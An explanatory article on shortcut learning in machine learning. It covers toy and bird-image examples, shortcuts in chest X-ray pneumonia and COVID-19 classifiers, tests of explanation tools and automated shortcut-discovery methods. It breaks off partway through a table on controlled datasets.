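# Shortcut learning in machine learning and the unknown set of shortcuts a model could exploit

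## What a shortcut is and what it means for the full set to be unknown

Shortcut learning is a common failure of machine learning in which a model reaches the right answers by using a cue that its designers did not intend. A model learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, and many rules usually fit the same examples. A shortcut is a rule that relies on an unintended cue, so it works on the training examples and others like them but fails when conditions change. Researchers have found shortcuts in image recognition, language processing, medical diagnosis and hiring software. They can test for known shortcuts and sometimes remove them, but nobody has a complete list.

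### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a fully connected neural network on 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a single star and half a single moon. Stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network classified all of these images correctly and also did well on new images with the same placement pattern. But its accuracy fell to 51.0% on 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere. A rule based only on position would score about the same, because a randomly placed shape lands in one of its usual quarters half of the time.

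An independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test uses new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Developers usually create one by shuffling their data and setting part of it aside. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as the freely placed stars and moons.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange the rules a model could follow in nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel, which is true of both shapes. A smaller set contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, so they give the right output on the training images but the wrong one on new images of the same kind. A still smaller set contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. The toy problem has at least three of these: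 shape, position, and the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. The intended rule, shape, is at the centre and keeps working when position and size vary. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail an o.o.d. test that the intended rule would pass.

Nothing in the training set-up favours the intended rule. *Shortcuts*, an article in The Gradient by three of the paper's authors, explains for general readers that position and shape both solve the training problem, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape. People still expect it to, because they would use shape themselves.

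In the same experiment, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which passes the same small filters over the whole image. Their version discards position by averaging the results across all positions before deciding. It scored 100% on both the training images and the freely placed ones. The test varied only position, so a network that counted white pixels could also have passed, and the score doesn't show that this network learned shape. An o.o.d. test exposes only shortcuts that depend on whatever the test changes, and someone has to think of varying size before they can test for a shortcut that depends on it.

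The pattern predates computers. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof, and an official commission found no trick. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture changed involuntarily at the correct tap. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

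### Landbirds and waterbirds

Most models come from empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary procedure of choosing the parameters θ that make the average error on the training examples as small as possible:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, n the number of examples and ℓ a measure of error. The expression has no term for which part of the input a rule should use, so ERM uses any correlation that lowers the error. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) criticizes ERM for this. ERM also tends to settle on the easy correlations, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for one simple task.

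The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a shortcut more formally. It calls a correlation between the label and an input feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. A spurious correlation is therefore a property of the data, and it can exist even if no model has ever used it.

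Their running example is sorting bird photographs into landbirds and waterbirds, and they use it to distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset. Waterbirds spend more of their time on water, so even a perfectly fair sample of the world's birds would link the background to the label. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people gathered the data. If every waterbird picture carried a photographer's signature and no landbird picture did, the signature would perfectly predict the label within the dataset, even though the two are unrelated in nature. Collecting pictures more carefully should remove this correlation, but the link between waterbirds and water will remain because it accurately reflects where the birds are.

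The example follows Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a rule that ignored the bird and used only the background would get 95% of the training images right. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

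Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on this data by ERM. The network classified every training image correctly, including those with rare combinations. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. The average was still high because it weights each combination by its share of the training data, and combinations with a misleading background make up very little of that data.

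### Why the data cannot label a cue as spurious

The background in Waterbirds counts as spurious because Sagawa and colleagues wanted to classify birds. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if someone wanted to classify the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be spurious.

Machine learning researchers mostly use the word in this task-dependent way, though they seldom say so. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by chance or through a common cause. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that used a causal definition. In far more papers, the objection was that a correlation would not generalize to new data (126) or was irrelevant to the task (104). In others, it was that the correlation was harmful (80)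 or that a human would not use it (53). A paper could count in more than one category.

These criteria can disagree with the statistical one. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. A statistician would call their correlation spurious because changing the tide would not brighten the night. But a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night sky might do reasonably well, and there is no obvious reason it would stop doing so. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user expects of the model and is rarely a property of the data itself.

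Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no algorithm can apply a causal definition of a shortcut from inputs and labels alone unless it makes some further assumption. In their example, the two features (a handwritten digit's shape and colour) and the label each have two possible values, and the data come in equal amounts from two sources.

Suppose first that shape determines the label, with 25% noise, and that colour then follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. Now suppose instead that colour determines the label, with 15% noise, and that shape follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. Shape is the stable feature under the first supposition and colour under the second. Once someone pools the two sources, however, both suppositions produce exactly the same data:

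| Features that match the label | Share of pooled examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

In both cases, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time, and 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. An algorithm that receives only the pooled examples cannot tell the two cases apart, and whichever feature it chooses will be wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled data in which the spurious features are related to the label, a different process with different stable features could have generated the same distribution.

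One existing method, environment inference for invariant learning, tries to infer the hidden sources by itself. On test data with a changed correlation, it scored 67.2% when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when colour was. The method has a built-in assumption about which feature is spurious, and that assumption suited only one of the two datasets.

Extra information can help distinguish a shortcut from the feature a model should learn. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a collection of photographs in which 80% of the cows from one country stand on green pasture, compared with 90% of those from another. This difference reveals that the background is a shortcut, since the features that make an animal a cow should not vary between countries. Developers commonly shuffle such collections together before training, which destroys this evidence. When Lin and colleagues kept the sources separate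 and applied the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed, it scored 66.4% with shape as the stable feature and 84.7% with colour. That is an improvement, but the method only addresses cues whose correlation with the label differs between the available sources. If 90% of the cows in both countries' photographs stood on grass, comparing the countries would not reveal that grass was a shortcut.

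### Three sets of cues

People who talk about "the shortcuts in a dataset" tend to conflate three sets of cues: those that correlate with the label in the data, those that a particular trained model relies on, and those that some model trained on such data could come to rely on. Geirhos and colleagues call the third set shortcut opportunities.

Correlated cues are the easiest to deal with. Once someone has named a cue, counting over the dataset shows whether it correlates with the label. Finding out whether a model uses the cue takes an experiment on that model, and the result can differ from what the count suggests. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did both for a task in which a language model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten surface cues passed their statistical checks. They then edited cues out of the sentences without changing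 how the sentences' meanings were related, and measured whether the model's predictions changed. BERT, a widely used language model, relied on nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same task data, relied on six. One cue, an "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with a "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of its associated label about tenfold, but neither model used it.

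So the lists of shortcuts that BERT and RoBERTa use differ, and neither covers what another model might learn from the same sentences. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses this difference mathematically. Its "model reliance" measures how much one model's predictions depend on a given variable. Its "model class reliance" is the range of that measure over all models of some type whose error is within a small margin ε of a good reference model's. A high upper end means that an accurate model could rely heavily on the variable, whether or not anyone has trained such a model yet. Someone still has to choose which variable to examine.

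Shortcut opportunities are the hardest of the three to list, largely because someone must name the cue first. In the stars and moons example, about half of the stars were on the left of the canvas and half on the right, and so were the moons, so horizontal position alone carried no information about the label. Neither did vertical position, but the two together predicted the label. A reasonable search that checked one coordinate at a time would have found no correlation, yet the network learned the combination. An image of that size has 40,000 pixels and about 800 million pairs of pixels, and a cue could also be a larger group of pixels or a texture. Some of the patterns that networks use are almost invisible to the human eye, as Geirhos and colleagues note, so people are unlikely to propose them as cues.

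The shortcuts available depend on the model as well as the data. The fully connected network could use position as a shortcut, but the convolutional one could not, because its design discarded position. A complete list of shortcuts would therefore have to cover every kind of model that someone might train on the data. Compiling it would also require deciding, for each cue, whether the designers intended the model to use it.

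The full set of shortcuts is unknown in the sense that a team can measure many correlations and test its model against every cue it can think of, and still not know how many cues it missed. Security engineers face a similar problem, since they have to defend software that contains flaws they have not yet discovered, and an attacker may find one first.

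## Hospital scans and the tools meant to reveal what a model relies on

In the stars and moons example, the researchers knew that position was a shortcut because they had created it. Medical images contain cues that nobody planned. Scanners from different manufacturers produce slightly different pictures, technicians place metal markers beside the patient, and some hospitals treat much sicker people than others. Any of these differences can correlate with a diagnosis, and a network may then use it instead of the signs of disease.

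### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's chest X-rays would work at another. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They reproduced CheXNet, an existing pneumonia detector, and trained it on scans from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. They used the Indiana scans only for testing.

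Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai scans (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Part of the gap probably reflected a real difference between the patients. Most Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because the software used to label Mount Sinai's reports counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

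Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. When they pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai data, about 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan had an AUC of 0.861.

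A network can follow that rule only if it can recognize the hospital from the scan. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test scans (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). The metal token that marks the patient's left or right side was an especially strong cue, but cropping it out would have left plenty of other evidence. In a sample of 100 NIH scans, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect that these other cues come from subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

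The pneumonia detectors had these AUCs:

| Training data | New scans from the training hospitals | Indiana scans |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The detector trained on both hospitals scored much higher than the other two in the middle column. Most of its advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals, where recognizing the hospital is enough to do well. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the detectors trained on one hospital, so it was hardly better at distinguishing patients with pneumonia from other patients in the same hospital.

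This detector still scored at least as high at Indiana as the other two, so adding a second hospital's data did not visibly hurt it there. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mainly shows that the i.i.d. test poorly predicted the score at Indiana. The size of the fall is also uncertain because only 39 Indiana scans showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 figure runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

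To isolate the effect of the disease rates, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
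| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital carried no information about the disease, and the two scores were almost the same. As the rates diverged, the score at the training hospitals rose and the score at Indiana fell. A developer who chose among these five networks by their i.i.d. test scores would have picked the one that did worst at Indiana. The order within the last column is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases, but the gap between the two scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

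The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of the patients who had portable scans on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. A network classified 6,254 test scans by department without error. Zech and colleagues worked out why only when they later looked through the images by hand. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency scans with inverted colours, so that air appeared white.

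Some models that rely on shortcuts would pass even a test at a new hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest tube, which then shows up on X-rays. A network could learn to detect the tube and score well wherever doctors follow this practice. In an emergency department, it might miss patients who do not have a tube yet, even though they most need the diagnosis.

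### COVID-19 scans from two sources

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could accurately detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what those networks relied on. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

The earlier groups had typically taken positive scans from one source and negative scans from another, and DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific publications and other online material, and their 112,120 negative images were the same NIH scans that Zech and colleagues had used. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Comparing sources can sometimes expose a shortcut, as with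 cows photographed in two countries, but only if each source contains both labels. Janizek explained in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that existing methods for reducing weaker correlations do not work on a perfect one.

The networks did well on new scans from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish scans, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from one region and one research team had published them. These networks also did well on data like their training data and poorly on the other dataset. The negative scans came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods, so the networks still had ways to tell them apart.

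Simpler models showed the same gap, so the network's size did not explain it. The gap also persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of the disease. This check tested whether the gap arose because the two datasets defined the disease differently. Images in publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal.

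To see which cues the networks used, they produced saliency maps, which give every pixel a score for its contribution to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, gradually blends a reference image x′ into the scan x and tracks how sensitive the network's output f is to each pixel i along the way:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here α sets the stage of the blend, from 0 to 1, and the average covers all stages and many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

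DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative scans look positive and positive scans look negative. Comparing the scans before and after shows that the networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. These changes show how the two sources of scans differ, and so what a network could use to classify them. The COVID-19 detectors used much of this information, since they reliably assigned the altered images to the new class.

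The most direct evidence came from editing the scans by hand. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative scan, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative scan and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. This means the odds rose about a millionfold and fell about 280-fold, respectively. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another negative scan, moving the shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive scans, raised the log odds by 6.57. Each figure comes from a single scan or pair, so these results prove that the cues can matter but don't show how often they decided a diagnosis.

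Even the half of the performance that remained on the Spanish data did not come entirely from medical knowledge. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and the difference in patients' positions was also present in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease, and that a test at a new hospital is not enough to rule out shortcuts. They base this on which cues were available in both datasets, and did not measure how much each one contributed.

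DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to check the datasets themselves, using networks that each respond to one specified cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate the positive scans from the negative ones, the cue correlates with the diagnosis. The detectors found both cues in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these checks could still contain shortcuts for which no one has built a detector.

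### Searching for a cue that nobody has named

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect the markers, because Zech and colleagues had already warned about them and anyone who reads X-rays knows that a letter beside the shoulder is not a sign of disease. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanation tools help people who don't already suspect a shortcut. They imagined an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

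The study tested three kinds of tool meant to explain a trained model. Feature attribution, tested in four versions, produces saliency maps. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as a clinical sign. Training-point ranking orders the training examples by how strongly they influenced the model's prediction for a given image.

Adebayo and colleagues needed models whose shortcuts they knew, so they planted the cues themselves. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, and added a cue to the training images of a single class. The cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a slight background blur, which they treat as invisible to users. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag onto the scans of all children who had not reached puberty.

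A planted cue is only a shortcut opportunity, so they also checked whether each model used it. Their "spurious score" takes images without the cue that the model f does not assign to the altered class j, adds the cue, and measures how often the prediction changes to j:

score = P( f(x with the cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

A model counted as "spurious" if its score exceeded 0.85 for one of the cues, and as "normal" only if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The comparison therefore covers only clear extremes, so a model that used a shortcut only half the time would belong to neither group.

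They then compared the explanations from spurious and normal models in three ways:

- **Known cue.** They compared a spurious model's explanation of an image that contained the cue with an ideal explanation that pointed only to the cue. High similarity means that the tool works when the user already has a suitable image.
- **Unknown cue.** They compared the explanations that spurious and normal models gave for images without the cue. High similarity means that the user has little chance of noticing a problem.
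- **False alarms.** They compared the explanations that the two kinds of model gave for images with the cue. High similarity means that the tool could make a normal model look defective.

They compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1, and they describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and scores above 0.75 as high. When the hand X-rays contained the tag, three of the four saliency methods scored between 0.65 and 0.67 on the known-cue measure, and the fourth, guided backpropagation, scored 0.81. The maps could find a visible cue, but they also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it. When maps from normal models were compared with the ideal map for a spurious model, they scored 0.46 to 0.61, and 0.73 to 0.81 in the dog photographs. All four methods performed poorly on the blur.

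The scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation scored 0.75 on the hand X-rays, so its maps looked much the same whether or not the model relied on the tag. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity, so their maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods could not reveal the unknown tag. The engineer in their example has no clean copy of the model to compare with, and a map of an untagged hand cannot highlight a tag.

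Concept activation detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms. It failed to detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, without the planted cue, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones.

Training-point ranking worked when the test image contained the cue, because more of the top-ranked training images then contained it too. But a user who does not know about the cue has no reason to choose such an image. The ranking can even mislead, because the training images that contain the cue all belong to one class, and a user may take a ranking full of examples from the right class as a sign that the model is working properly.

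Each tool therefore requires users to supply part of what they are trying to find. A saliency map needs an image that contains the cue and the class that the cue favours. Concept activation needs the cue as a concept, and training-point ranking needs a test image that contains the cue.

### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the tools on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants looked at the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received one of the three kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. At random, the researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other "blinded". The median ratings were as follows:

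| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that knew about the possible cues and used concept activation gave a median rating below the midpoint. No blinded group rejected the spurious model, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools was effective without prior knowledge of the cues.

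The explanations did affect the blinded participants, whose median rating of the spurious model was 3 with any of the tools and 4 without one, a statistically significant difference. With training-point ranking, they rated the normal model just as low. With saliency maps and concept activation, they rated the normal model one point higher than the spurious one, so these tools seem to have given them a slight indication that the spurious model was defective. A rating of 3 would still be a weak reason to keep a defective model out of a hospital.

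### A classifier in place of the human user

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even if people cannot see it. They also criticized the similarity measures. In one of their tests, a saliency map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, while an ideal map scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found that unrelated images normally score close to zero, so the meaning of a given score seems to depend heavily on the images.

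Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. They planted a small square, a stripe or image-wide noise as a shortcut in two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 50% means it did no better than guessing.

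Using saliency maps, the classifier identified the shortcut-reliant networks with 98.7% to 100% accuracy on one dataset, depending on the cue, and 72% to 83% on the other. Across the two datasets, accuracy was 68% to 89% with training-point ranking and 57% to 74% with a method that extracts concepts from the network's internal activity. Most surprisingly, saliency maps from the first dataset still gave at least 98% accuracy when the images lacked the planted cue and belonged to classes the cue had never accompanied, although nothing in them would have alerted a person. Relying on a shortcut for one class apparently changes how a network processes the others.

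This fits with the weak similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured between maps from spurious and normal models. The maps differ, but a person looking at one model's maps doesn't know what the difference means. The classifier could learn what it means from 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the cue it later had to detect. Nobody can build that training set for a cue they haven't thought of. The results would be more useful to the engineer if a classifier trained on stripes could also recognize a network that relied on a hospital tag, but each of these scores comes from training and testing on the same cue.

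### Automated searches in 2026

Researchers often discover shortcuts by chance or intuition, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Newer methods try to find shortcuts in text, sound and images without starting from a list of candidates.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses language models to describe what a sound classifier responds to. The system splits a recording into 0.1-second pieces, masks different combinations of them, and estimates how much each piece matters to the classifier's output. It keeps roughly the most important 10% of the pieces and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining sound. For each class, a text model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings and proposes five concepts that recur in that class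 but not in others. The system keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

To test the system, Bolaños and colleagues paired each of five target sounds with a companion that naturally occurs alongside it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target recordings that included the companion and another on recordings without it. They checked whether the first classifier had learned a shortcut by testing it with and without the companion sound. The score averages recall (the share of examples the classifier recognizes) over target and non-target sounds.

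| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without companion | Concept that exposed the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None (no shortcut learned) |

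Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the system clearly named three of the companion sounds. For the fourth, it produced only "continuous sound", which someone would have to trace to the wind by listening to the recordings. Only one of the six audio models identified the wind by itself, and a user could not have known in advance which model to trust.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning a companion sound never appeared among the concepts for a classifier that had not learned to use it. The lists contained other unexpected concepts, however. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, four of the six audio models supported "beep" and only three supported "applause". The beeps were probably fragments of music that the system had cut off abruptly, since half of the 30 recordings had music-related labels. "Explosion" also appeared, apparently because the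 audio models misidentified the applause.

Bolaños and colleagues regard unexpected concepts as a strength because they can reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. But a user who did not know the right answer would have to investigate "beep" and "explosion" as seriously as "laughter". The system works without a list of possible cues, but it needs audio models that can recognize and describe the relevant sound, and a person who can judge whether that sound belongs to the task. The system would probably also have difficulty with a cue that lasts for the whole recording, such as the hum of a particular microphone, because it searches for the moments that matter most.

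Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, instead look inside vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. They train a second network to imitate part of the calculation in each layer with only a few features active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as wheels or windows. The weights between the features form a "concept circuit", a map of which concepts contribute to which others.

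To test whether these links matter, Chen and colleagues disabled the ten concepts most strongly linked to each of 50 classes of photographs. The accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and captions, fell from 60% to 22%. Disabling random concepts did not reduce accuracy.

One method of searching for shortcuts compares how strongly a concept is linked to a class with how often the two appear together. A strong link to a concept that rarely appears with the class suggests a shortcut. The method flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found by other means. That agreement is encouraging, but two examples cannot show how many shortcuts the method misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

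Chen and colleagues describe the discovery as automatic, though a person still has to look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and decide what it represents. Lee and colleagues explain how this can go wrong using an imagined translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that responds to these examples could represent "doctor" or "male", and no one can tell which from the training data alone. Someone has to test the neuron on sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors. Features can also depend on the data researchers used to extract them. In one case Lee and colleagues cite, a feature linked to refusing requests in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

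Chen and colleagues' rule also depends on which images they count. It requires a reference collection in which the misleading cue is uncommon, so they combined photographs from three datasets to reduce the bias of any one. This should help with a photographer's signature or a hospital tag that appears in only one of the datasets, but not with a cue that accompanies the class almost everywhere. Their method labels a concept "causal" if it has a strong link and often appears with the class, and water behind waterbirds or a chest tube beside a collapsed lung could easily meet both conditions.

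## Controlled datasets that show why training picks one cue over another

A chest X-ray can contain signs of disease and a hospital's marker, but nobody can say exactly how easily a network can detect each one. Researchers therefore study why training favors one cue over another by building datasets in which they control the cues. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave every example two cues, an intended feature and a possible shortcut. They separately varied each cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

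### Two cues with separate controls

Each example has a label y, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, z_c for the intended (or "core") feature and z_s for the shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. Guessing the label from the number's sign is right with probability

ρ = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2))

where erf is a standard function for areas under a bell curve. A centre of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a centre of 1.04 gives 85%.

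The network never receives the two numbers directly. Hermann and colleagues multiply each one by a random direction w in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor α, then add the results:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input but no more reliable, like printing a hospital tag in bigger letters. Other experiments controlled availability by passing a feature through several layers of a random network, so recovering it took a more complicated calculation.

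Using the shortcut is not always a mistake, because two imperfect cues together can be more accurate than one. If the intended feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, the best possible classifier for this data still uses the shortcut, but gives the intended feature about two and a half times as much weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured only the excess. They tested each network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of z_s and z_c and calculated

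reliance = (2/n) ( |Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(z_s,i)| − |Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(z_c,i)| )

where n is the number of combinations and ŷᵢ is the network's answer, coded as 0 or 1. The result is +1 if the answers follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the intended feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

When both cues were 90% predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the intended feature. This bias towards the more available cue grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. It was small in networks that could compute only weighted sums of their inputs, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it.

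Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and made each shape's colour a cue to the image's label. A standard image network, ResNet-18, favoured the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if that colour was the less predictive cue. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

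Hermann and colleagues then trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive and the background less so. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. They concluded that the background must be more available than the bird. This reasoning is circular by itself, because they inferred availability from the preference it is supposed to explain. But they also changed availability directly. The networks relied more on the bird when it was enlarged, and when the background was grey, noisy or missing patches.

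### Easy features and harmless correlations

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-based training to settle on features that are easy to extract. Even a perfect spurious correlation can therefore be harmless. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this with images made of two halves, like dominoes. The bottom half contained the intended feature, and the top half contained a cue that matched the label in every training image.

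Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer of a trained network, a simple classifier labels an image using the training images with the most similar representations at that layer. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label stops changing, so a low number means an easy image. In the table below, the numbers in brackets are average prediction depths, and the last column gives the network's accuracy after the researchers blanked out the top half of each image.

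| Intended feature (bottom) | Spurious cue (top) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
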